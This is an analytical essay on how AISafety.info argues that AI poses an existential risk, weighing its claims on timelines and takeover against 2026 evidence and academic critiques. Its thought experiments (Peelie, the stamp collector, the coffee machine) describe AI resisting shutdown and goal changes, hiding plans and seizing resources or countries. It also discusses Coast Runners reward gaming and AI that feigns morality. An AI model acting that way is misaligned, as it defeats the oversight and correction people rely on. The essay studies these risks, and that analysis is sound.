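# How AISafety.info argues that AI is an existential risk

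## What is AISafety.info, and how does it explain AI risk?

AISafety.info is a website that answers questions about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence. Robert Miles, a British science communicator with a YouTube channel on AI safety, started the project, which is also called Stampy. Most of the site is short answers to single questions, with links to related ones. In 2025 the team added two introductions for the general public, a single narrative article and a series of 14 short ones. These present the site's whole argument in order.

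### From a chat bot to a website

Stampy began as a bot on Miles's Discord server, a chat forum for supporters of the channel. Miles described it in Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast. The bot searched the comments under Miles's videos for questions and posted one in the forum every few hours. Members argued over the answer and drafted a reply, which went back to YouTube only after other members had put enough "stamps" on it. A stamp counted for more if the person giving it had earned many stamps for earlier replies. Everyone's score depended on everyone else's, so Miles had a program solve for all the scores at once as a system of linear equations, with Miles's own score fixed at one.

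Volunteers and editors write the answers on AISafety.info, which anyone can read. The site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft when it published *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* in 2023. Paid editors had improved and expanded the material during two "Distillation Fellowships", volunteers had built the software, and weekend write-a-thons had brought in new contributors. An edit button on each answer opened the underlying document, where any reader could leave a comment. The team wanted a single resource for all audiences, from people new to the subject to people looking for research work in it.

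The site also has a chatbot for questions that don't have a written answer. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, a program searches a curated collection of AI safety writing for relevant snippets and passes them to a language model, which writes a summary with links to the sources. The team warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up.

### What the site covers

AISafety.info's *What is this site about?* limits the site's subject in three ways. The harm has to be on the scale of human extinction. It has to come from future systems that can outsmart people, which excludes the harms of present-day software. And the AI has to be acting in ways that its designers and users did not intend, which excludes, for example, a terrorist who gets an obedient AI to design a weapon. The site's team grants that many smaller risks matter too. The third limit excludes much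 of what other people would count as catastrophic AI risk, so a reader who rejects the site's case may still worry about other routes to disaster.

On the same page, the team says it wants to inform people about the extinction risk without advocating any particular policy. It also wants the content to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to represent all the major positions where they disagree, which they often do. But most AI safety researchers already think the problem is serious enough to work on, so this second aim may not cover the views of people who think the whole field is mistaken.

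### Some terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing the chance of a good future. Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people in most important domains, including science, strategy and persuasion. Estimates of when either will arrive are called timelines. AISafety.info treats the two levels as separate concepts but adds in a footnote that many risk scenarios involve a rapid move from the first to the second.

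*A case for AI safety*, AISafety.info's single-article introduction, defines an AI as having a goal if it consistently acts to push toward a particular outcome across different situations. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, because all its moves push toward checkmate and change in response to the opponent's moves. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't require the AI to be conscious or have feelings.

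An agent is an AI system that acts on its own to bring about some outcome, while a tool answers or assists. Alignment means making a system's goals match what people intend, and a system whose goals don't match is misaligned. In a takeover, an AI system seizes lasting control of the world from people. The site's argument relies heavily on two claims about goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system could have any final goals, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as having resources and staying switched on, are useful for very different final goals.

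### The two introductions

The series of 14 articles, AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, has four parts, and its summary gives the argument in four steps:

- AI systems far smarter than people may come soon, because progress is fast and human level is not the limit.
- These systems may end up opposed to people, because they may pursue goals that differ from ours.
- The consequences could include takeover and human extinction, though safely developed AI could bring great benefits.
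- Humanity has no real plan and needs to get its act together, and readers may be able to help.

*A case for AI safety* covers much the same ground in the form of a story. The team explained the purpose of each text in *Community Feedback Request*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place. Both are written for a "reasonably smart member of the general public", and the team wanted them to be frank, concise and non-combative so that people would be willing to send them to friends and family. The short introduction takes 16 minutes to read and suits someone who will only ever read one article on AI safety. The long one suits someone already curious about the ideas. Its articles take three to five minutes each, or 42 to 70 minutes in total, and each can also be read alone as an introduction to its topic.

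The two introductions differ more in tone than in argument. The long introduction's summary hedges its claims with "may" and "could". The short introduction, in its April 2025 version, begins by comparing society to a frog in slowly heating water. After reporting that AI companies expect human-level AI within a decade, it tells the reader to "Read that again". Some of its claims have no hedges at all. It compares people facing a superintelligence with its own objective to a novice playing a chess grandmaster, and says the exact path to defeat "matters less than its inevitability". The closing paragraphs name no law or treaty, but they express hope for the "collective will to demand better safeguards", which goes beyond informing people and fits poorly with the aim of not advocating policy.

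### Miles's way of explaining

Miles was explaining AI risk on video years before these texts existed, first as a guest on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computing, and later on his own channel. In August 2025 he told Liron Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, that the core concepts are not complicated and that one can simplify them a great deal without saying anything false. He credited his skill at explaining them to repetition, including a lot of time answering strangers' questions on Reddit and noticing where people got bored or lost.

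His best-known example is the stamp collector, from Computerphile's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), which lasts eight minutes. A stamp collector builds a machine to get stamps, and the machine turns out to be deadly. Miles's target is the assumption that a general artificial intelligence would resemble a human one. The workings of such a machine are set out most clearly in an article by the AI researcher Nick Hay, *The Stamp Collecting Device*, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S* quotes:

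1. The device runs for one year and has an internet connection, through which it sends and receives packets of data.
2. It contains a model of the universe, which gives the likelihood of each state of the world and can simulate the effect of any packet sent.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected.
4. The device outputs the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

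For each sequence the device could send, the model predicts the number of stamps at the end of the year. All the device does is send the sequence with the highest prediction. A sequence that wins a few eBay auctions ranks above one that does nothing. A sequence that gets more stamps by fraud ranks higher still, and so does one that kills people, provided it ends with more stamps. The device has nothing corresponding to malice, and human lives affect the ranking only if they affect the number of stamps.

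The site's nickname does come from here. Miles told Clearer Thinking that Stampy was a stamp-collecting bot whose name referred to the old video.

Miles likes to let someone fix an example and then show that the fix fails. On the podcast he imagined a program whose only goal is to raise the balance of a company's bank account, and Greenberg proposed making it value money only up to a million dollars. Miles answered that the program could still accept theft and hacking as ways to reach the million. He added that a real program can never be certain of an outcome, so it has to rank plans by expected value, which is value weighted by probability. If a plan has a 99 per cent chance of yielding the million and otherwise yields nothing, its expected value is $990,000; at 99.9 per cent it is $999,000. Because extra certainty always adds a little expected value, the capped program may overshoot into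 the billions to be safe, or keep building redundant machines to recount the money.

He readily acknowledges that such stories are idealised. He told Greenberg that no real system behaves like a perfect maximiser, since nobody could compute the result of every possible course of action. He also said that any specific example "will seem silly", and that a real machine would probably choose a different strategy from the one he picks. He defends the idealisation by arguing that engineers are trying to approximate it, and that the closer they get, the more their systems will share its problems. The stamp collector story is therefore relevant to real AI only to the extent that real AI comes to resemble a maximiser, and the story can't show whether it will.

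Dalcol (2021) took the story differently, retelling it in a thread of posts as one about a stamp-getting machine that becomes "a murder machine". Dalcol called thought experiments designed to make people fear AI bizarre, even when they are meant to encourage responsibility. Dalcol also saw in them a Western habit of thought that denies the colonial past, and suggested that some such beliefs could be self-fulfilling. This criticism doesn't affect the logic of N(s), but it does point to a drawback of Miles's method, which is that people remember the killing more easily than the caveats.

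### The same devices on the site

The short introduction shares much of this style. It tells of a machine whose only goal is that its owner never runs out of coffee, a harmless errand that ends in disaster. This resembles one of Miles's Computerphile videos, in which a robot knocks over a vase on its way to make tea. The writers call the coffee story "contrived" before they tell it, much as Miles would. They also draw comparisons from ordinary life, writing that human-level AI could arrive before the reader next needs to renew a passport, and that schools that chase test scores sacrifice the joy of learning. Their humour is dry, as when they concede that the first superintelligence "will not be a barista", or propose to call an AI's propaganda campaigns "information initiatives".

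The resemblance is weaker in the alarming passages. Miles usually speaks calmly, and he acknowledged in the conversation with Shapira that this might leave out some of the urgency the subject deserves. The short introduction conveys most of that urgency, but it is also looser than his rule about false sentences seems to allow. The sentence "Breakthroughs that once required decades now happen quarterly" conveys a mood well enough, but it is hard to tell which breakthroughs it refers to.

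### Who wrote what

The AISafety.info team wrote the 2025 introductions, and members including Vishakha Agrawal and Algon (a username) posted them on LessWrong. Miles founded the project and clearly influenced how it explains things, but the sentences should not be quoted as his. A shared style is poor evidence of authorship, since examples like Hay's stamp-collecting device circulate freely in the field.

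Miles's job was to bring in readers. Manifund's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a funding application, set out plans for a quiet launch on specialist forums, then a "hard launch" with a video for Miles's audience. That audience is large for the subject. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) roughly estimated that people had spent 31.6 million minutes watching his channel, assuming that viewers watch a third of each video. Abramovitch also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best, and reported that all of them named Miles first.

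When the team published the two introductions, it announced that Miles was making a video to accompany them, which it expected to bring in many readers. The video was unfinished when the team wrote *Keep Stampy Alive*, AISafety.info's undated appeal for donations, so the hard launch had not happened either. By then the project was down to a minimal staff and had halved its spending to about $6,000 a month. The appeal had raised $395 of the $40,000 it sought, which would fund another three or four months.

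## Why does the site say that AI smarter than people may come soon?

The first four articles of the long introduction argue for the first step in the site's case. They date from 2025, and events have since tested some of their claims.

### Growth in computing power

AISafety.info attributes recent progress to four quantities that grow exponentially. The team took its figures in April 2025 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Spending on training grows by a factor of 2.6 each year and had reached the order of a hundred million dollars for the largest runs. Hardware delivers 1.35 times as many computations per dollar each year. Algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, so a model needs a third of the computing power it would have needed a year earlier to perform equally well. The amount of data used to train language models also triples each year.

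The writers don't multiply the rates together, but doing so gives the yearly growth in what they call "effective computing power". Money and hardware together give 2.6 × 1.35, or about 3.5 times as much computing power each year. Better algorithms multiply that by 3, to about 10.5. Data isn't a further factor, because the extra computing power is partly used to work through more data.

The figure of 3.5 is lower than the 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI recommends as a summary of the trend in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which the article's own footnote links to. The article's yearly rates also don't match its 14-year total. At 3.5 times a year, computing power would have grown about 40 million times between 2010 and 2024, but the writers say that the largest models of 2024 used "billions of times" more. Epoch AI's rate for the largest models over that period, 5.3 times a year,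 gives about 14 billion.

Missing data is probably part of the explanation. When Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips, more chips and longer training, the three rates multiplied to about 3.6, while the total measured directly was 4.2. Epoch AI attributed the difference to each factor missing data for different models. The writers may also have used the wrong hardware rate. They describe 1.35 as growth in computations per dollar, but *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, by Rahman, gives almost the same rate, 36% a year, for the raw speed of chips. The newer numbers agree much better. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. Those multiply to 5.2, close to the dashboard's direct figure of 5 for language models.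 The site's rates for computing power were therefore too low.

The factor of 3 for algorithms is harder to estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each year's public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. But the models were tiny, and Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help more in larger training runs. So the experiment doesn't refute the site's figure, but it suggests that much of what people call better algorithms is better data.

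### Is human level close?

AISafety.info gives four reasons to expect human-level AI "in decades or maybe even just a few years":

- AI took only a few years to go from high-school level to PhD level at answering questions in science, mathematics and programming, so a few more years might cover the rest.
- Researchers don't agree on any clear ingredient that current systems lack. Nobody can rule out the "scaling hypothesis", which says that training similar systems with more computing power will keep making them smarter.
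- Models of how much computing power it would take to train a human-level system tend to predict AGI in the coming decades.
- The people who know the technology best expect it soon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind say a few years. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, academics with no tie to the companies, say 5 to 20.

The writers conclude that "intuition, modeling, and experts all point in a similar direction", but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the reasons are mostly not independent. For the models of computing needs, the writers guess that a human-level system needs at most ten billion times today's computing power. Effective computing power would grow that much in just under ten years at 10.5 times a year, and raw computing power in about 18 years at 3.5 times a year. But if spending grew 2.6 times a year for ten years, the cost of the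 largest training run would rise from $100 million to about $1.4 trillion. The forecast holds only if the trends continue, which the first reason on the list also assumes. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives 2036 as the median date for transformative AI from one of Epoch AI's models, and adds that the model's default inputs extrapolate historical trends and don't represent the considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

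The experts have also seen the same trends. Hinton and Bengio are independent of the companies, so they shouldn't be suspected of hyping a product, but they don't have separate evidence. The lack of an agreed missing ingredient is the most independent of the four reasons and perhaps the weakest, because people can agree that something is missing but disagree about what it is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, a growing number of researchers see the big labs' language models as a dead end and want new architectures.

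Yann LeCun, one of the best-known doubters, also dismisses the risk of extinction. AISafety.info quotes his remark that human-level AI is very far off, though "it may not be decades, but it's several years". It is fair to quote this as a concession on timing, but the remark still leaves decades open. It also doesn't support the scaling hypothesis, because LeCun doubts that current approaches will make fast progress.

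A list of famous names also does not show how widely experts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047.

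These dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. But the panel's standard is higher than the site's, which requires only that AI can do people's jobs, and a lower standard would make the dates earlier. Even so, the panel's answers fit the site's "decades" much better than its "few years".

### Room above human level

AISafety.info argues that AI could go well past human level. Evolution can't plan ahead, and humans are only the first generally intelligent system that worked, so there is no reason to think that their design is close to the best one. AI developers also escape some of evolution's constraints, such as the need for a human head to fit through the birth canal, and can build a computer that fills a warehouse. Signals can travel millions of times faster in a computer than in a brain, and a machine with a million times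 more computing power per second could do the same thinking in a millionth of the time. An AI could also edit its own code, work without rest and make copies of itself.

The advantage of copying is already visible. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is more than any human assistant could work in a day, though running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

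Some people reply that success depends less on intelligence than on determination or courage. The writers answer that developers could optimise those traits too. A commenter on the article objected that more courage isn't always better, because the surest way to get rich is to own something that reliably makes a profit, and courage gets in the way of that. Another commenter answered that a machine could probably still beat people on courage and caution together. That seems right, and it is enough to support the article's claim that people are not the best possible design. The article doesn't show how much more a better design could achieve. A mind a million times faster would still have to wait for a slow physical experiment, and the writers accept that such a system couldn't solve every problem.

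### From human level to superintelligence

The next article argues that superintelligence would not take "centuries" to follow human-level AI. This answers a weak form of the objection, since a doubter is more likely to say decades. AISafety.info points to exponential growth in investment, hardware and software, and to the chance that a new idea could bring a sudden leap, as the Manhattan Project did for the power of bombs. It also suggests that human intelligence may cover only a narrow part of the possible range, so AI would pass through it quickly. In chess and Go, it says, AI went from matching the best players to being far stronger in just years.

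That is true of both games. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, and the next year AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games, beat that version 100 games to none. But chess is a poor example of AI passing quickly through the human range. Programs could play a full game badly in the 1950s, and a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, so progress from beginner to champion took about four decades. Games are also unusually easy to practise. A program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of each game immediately, and AlphaGo Zero used most of its computing power on simulated games. Programming and mathematics share some of this advantage, because a computer can often check the answer. Strategy, persuasion and laboratory science mostly don't, and the site's definition of superintelligence includes all three.

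The writers give most weight to the argument that AI will speed up AI research. Better AI does more of the research, the research produces better AI sooner, and the new AI does more research still. A single system might rewrite itself in this way, or companies might spend what they earn from AI on improving it. How fast the loop runs depends on what else research needs. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, progress in software is proportional to

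(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

On this model, ten times more labour, human or AI, makes progress about 3.5 times faster if computing power stays the same, and ten times faster if computing power also grows tenfold. A company with many AI researchers can therefore still be held up waiting for experiments to finish.

*Predictions about future AI* says that the site's team has no precise predictions of takeoff speed, and that estimates depend on how hard it is to design superintelligent systems and how much AI will help.

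### How the 2025 claims have aged

The first article says that the "horizon length" of AI doubles every seven months, a figure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. The site blurs this distinction a little when it explains that newer systems can "remain coherent in their thinking" on longer tasks.

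Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's revised 2026 estimates, puts the newer rate at about 10 times a year, or a doubling every three and a half months, and expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes (discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). At the stricter 80% success standard, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert had just predicted 3.4 hours for the end of the year. The panel's long-range dates could still be right, but progress on this benchmark was faster than its median expert expected. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become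 harder to measure.

The speed-up may cover fewer areas than it appears to. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically.

In April 2025, AISafety.info reported "only modest" progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that are hard even for experts, and joked that its writers hadn't checked in the past hour. Scores on older exams show how quickly such assessments become outdated. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Understanding AI puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%, because some of the questions contain errors. Research mathematics is now a harder test. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many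 of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

The site's emphasis on computing power now looks less justified. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent gain to better algorithms but still called computing power an important foundation. If so, limiting the size of training runs would slow progress less than the site's growth rates suggest. On the same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of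 training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that AI must not improve itself recursively without human oversight.

AI now does a substantial share of AI research, as the writers predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed without help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI noted that the mix of tasks had changed, so part of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. People still choose the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. A study described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't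 yet do open-ended AI research* also tentatively found that agents struggle with open-ended research.

People disagree about how much all this speeds up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its computing power for experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share of the increase below half. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length,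 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost a year later, in which case its faster progress is not yet evidence of the loop that the site describes.

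## Why does the site say such AI could turn against people and win?

Articles 5 to 9 of the long introduction take for granted that superintelligence will arrive within a few decades. From there, the writers argue in five steps that it could take control of the world from people and keep it:

1. People will build AI agents as well as tools. According to AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, a good planning tool is easy to turn into an agent: someone tells it to keep finding actions that make a goal more likely, and to carry them out. Once the tool plans much better than people do, having people direct it makes it slower and less profitable. And some developers will build agents just "for the heck of it".
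2. The agents' goals may not match ours. AISafety.info's *AI’s goals may not match ours* lists three obstacles. Developers can't see what an AI values, they don't know exactly what to tell it to value, and they don't know how to make it value what they tell it.
3. Different goals bring conflict. In AISafety.info's *Different goals may bring AI into conflict with us*, the writers argue that almost any goal gives a powerful AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering.
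4. A superintelligence could win. In the eighth article, AISafety.info suggests that it could outcompete people in business, manipulate them, hack their devices, copy itself, invent weapons, and do all of this at once.
5. People could not recover from the loss. The reason, in AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, is that an AI that takes control for its own long-term purposes will also hold on to it.

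The claim about agents has held up best over time. In 2025, the site's examples were OpenAI's Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser, and a similar feature of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's use of agents in October 2026, described earlier, goes far beyond those examples. The other four steps are more contested.

### Possible or likely?

The step about goals includes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have any final goals. The site's page *What is the orthogonality thesis?* (September 2025 version) uses the thesis to answer people who expect AI to become good automatically as it becomes smarter. The page concedes that the thesis alone shows only that misaligned superintelligence is possible, not that misalignment is likely or that alignment is hard.

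Critics accuse advocates of forgetting this concession. They say advocates defend the thesis as a modest claim about what is possible, then argue as though an AI's goals were drawn at random from all imaginable goals. Very few of those goals are compatible with human survival, so a random draw would almost certainly be fatal. But developers don't draw goals at random, because they are trying to build something people want.

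The site's page rejects the random-draw reading in a footnote, so the charge doesn't apply there. An older page, *Why would an AI do bad things?*, comes closer to the mistake in its October 2024 version. It gives orthogonality as the reason why "we can't expect it to care by default". That is fair if it means we can't take an AI's good will for granted, but the orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect ill will or indifference either. Even people who are much more confident of disaster distinguish the claim about which goals a superintelligence could have in principle from the claim about which goals current methods produce in practice, which needs its own evidence. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the two claims in separate sentences.

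Some people reject even the modest claim. Certain moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, expect a sufficiently intelligent being to discover those truths and live by them. The philosopher Steve Petersen suggests that an AI with complex goals might come to see its human creators as earlier versions of itself, and so try to further their aims. If either view is right, the risk is lower, but neither is safe enough to rely on, since a being could understand a moral truth without being motivated by it.

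To argue that this outcome is likely and not just possible, the site relies on two other claims. One is that human values are complex, so a slightly wrong description of them could be disastrous. The site compares this to describing a good car in a page of text, forgetting to mention noise, and getting a great car that "blasts your ears off". This worry has weakened a little because existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so developers may not need to write the description themselves. But the older page already argues that an AI can understand what we mean without caring about it.

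The other claim is that training may give an AI the wrong goal. The short introduction's example is an AI that researchers trained to get a high score in *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing game. They expected it to win races, but it went round in a loop collecting power-ups and never finished the course. AISafety.info presents this as a gap between the goals that people intend and the goals that an AI learns, but the AI did exactly what the researchers had rewarded, which was the wrong measure. The example shows how hard it is to specify what we want, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI would adopt a goal that we had stated correctly. On that question, AISafety.info offers only the argument that training an AI to act morally may produce one that pretends to, and that developers understand too little about how it works to tell the difference.

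The researchers could also see what the boat was doing and change the reward. The site says there may be only one chance to get a powerful AI's goals right, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals may work against any attempt to correct it.

### Oranges, coffee and milk

The site explains instrumental convergence through Peelie, a robot that cares only about peeling oranges. It works out what Peelie should do by asking which actions would lead to more peeled oranges. Peelie has reasons to get money for oranges and knives, and to persuade people never to turn it off, since it can't peel oranges while it is off. It also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because if it started peeling lemons it would peel fewer oranges. It should seize the building "just in case", and then the country, in case people there object to the first seizure. It should also hide these plans.

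The coffee story in the short introduction works the same way but escalates more gradually. An AI that must make sure its owner never runs out of coffee begins by ordering supplies. It then gets its own transport in case deliveries fail, and acquires farmland and controls the weather in case the climate changes. The introduction doesn't expect anyone to build either machine, and it adds a more realistic case in which an AI with the goal to "reduce global conflict" starts as a mediator and ends up controlling armies, banks and communications.

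These goals are all simple, and none of them is ever finished. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. He points out that hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk. Most of the work people give AI today is more like fetching milk than guaranteeing coffee forever. Miles's example of the capped bank balance showed that limiting the amount isn't enough to make a goal safe, but a tight time limit removes many of the reasons for seizing a country.

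A reader of the Peelie article asked why the robot couldn't also have the goal of not harming humans, and why a superintelligence couldn't hold several values. AISafety.info replied that this is a key question, and that the threat would be greatly reduced if a typical superintelligence did place significant value on people. It referred the reader back to the article on goals.

This candid answer makes the argument for conflict depend heavily on the argument about goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, because it may care at least modestly about their people. An AI with a little concern for people might likewise keep them alive if that required little sacrifice. But it might not leave them in charge, since they could then turn it off.

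### What would an AI with random goals do?

The site's claim is that "almost any" powerful system that optimises the world would find such strategies useful. Gallow tested a claim of this kind, as made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia and represented its desires by a function D, which gives each possible world W a number for how well it satisfies Sia. If an act A leads to each world with probability P(W | A), its expected utility is

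EU(A) = sum over all worlds W of P(W | A) × D(W)

Gallow then chose the numbers D(W) at random, favouring no world over any other. As a result, for any two acts A and B, EU(A) − EU(B) is as likely to be positive as negative. So if you know only that Sia is rational, you should think it as likely to prefer seizing resources to dancing the Macarena as the reverse.

Gallow found that when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, keeping its current desires, and choices that allow more choices later. For example, suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, the first is Sia's favourite only one time in ten, so on the first day it waits nine times in ten.

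But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so if Sia picks a plan and sticks to it, it will probably play. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, which would undercut Peelie's objection to lemons.

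A commenter on Gallow's draft imagined a more realistic world, where an agent can improve its technology early and use it later, and expected that doing so would be best for most random goals. Gallow answered that more plans begin by gaining power, but that these plans also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger. The commenter then objected that the right test is how many of the best plans start in the same way, for example by improving technology, rather than how two complete plans compare. The game with ten prizes shows the difference, because Sia is as likely to prefer the first prize to the fifth as the reverse, yet it nearly always begins by waiting.

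We don't yet know which way the biases point in a world like ours. Gallow's result refutes the idea that rationality and random goals are enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. But it doesn't show that a powerful AI would leave us alone, and it has little bearing on AI whose goals come from training.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found more truth in the claim. He measured an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about. This measure often can't rank two options, because an agent that is happy with most outcomes wants protection from the few worst, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few best. But an agent with absolute power, which can bring about any outcome with certainty, can't do better whatever its goals are, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The argument is therefore most useful for predicting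 the behavior of an AI with a good chance of ruling the world, and much less useful for one among many rivals of similar strength. So the site's case for conflict is only as strong as the case that a superintelligence could win.

### From wanting power to taking over

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will tend to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that these theorems don't prove enough to support the argument for existential risk. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

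One of the theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. It compares all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. In a simplified case, a patient agent can settle in either of two rooms or in a shutdown state. Shutdown has the highest reward in only a third of the shuffles, so "most" agents avoid it.

Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. With ten dream states and two rooms, a dream state has the highest reward in ten shuffles out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to dream. If a clever agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour, and the result about shutdown is also in doubt. If the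 agent really would go to Dreamland, then engineers can easily fix the problem by offering it Dreamland instead of shutdown.

Thorstad leaves room for less formal arguments, and the Peelie article makes one. Its argument doesn't use the theorems, so their failure doesn't weaken it. The bank example is a bigger problem for the argument because it raises the reader's question about a second goal. Peelie would rob the bank because it values nothing that the robbery would damage. Again, whether a real AI would do so depends on what it learned to value.

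### Could a superintelligence win?

The eighth article first compares a conflict between AI and people to one between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than people but would lose a war with us even if there were as many of them, which shows that strength doesn't decide such conflicts. But one person alone in a forest has little power over chimpanzees, because human power comes largely from tools, organisation and knowledge built up over generations. An AI would have much of that knowledge from the start, but people would at first own the factories and power stations. People also design AIs, test them and have switches to turn them off, whereas chimpanzees never had such control over humans.

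The other comparison is with playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. You can't predict his moves, because if you could, you would play as well as he does, but you can predict that they will be better than yours. The site says this works only where there are many strategies to search through. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful child. The real world is complex enough, but the comparison also holds only if the stronger player doesn't start too far behind. If Carlsen gave up his queen and both rooks, a decent club player would usually beat him. How far behind an AI would start depends on how much money, computing power and access people had already given it, and the 2026 figures on agents suggest that they may give it a lot.

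The two introductions express very different levels of confidence. In the long one, a misaligned superintelligence "may well" find a winning plan, and the result would "probably" be the loss of most of what we value. The short one's "inevitability", quoted earlier, is a much stronger claim. It applies only once a superintelligent AI is pursuing its own objective, so it covers only the last steps of the argument, but the chess comparison still doesn't support so strong a word. Differences in confidence also compound across the argument's five steps. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. At 95% each, it would be about 77%.

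### Would the loss be permanent?

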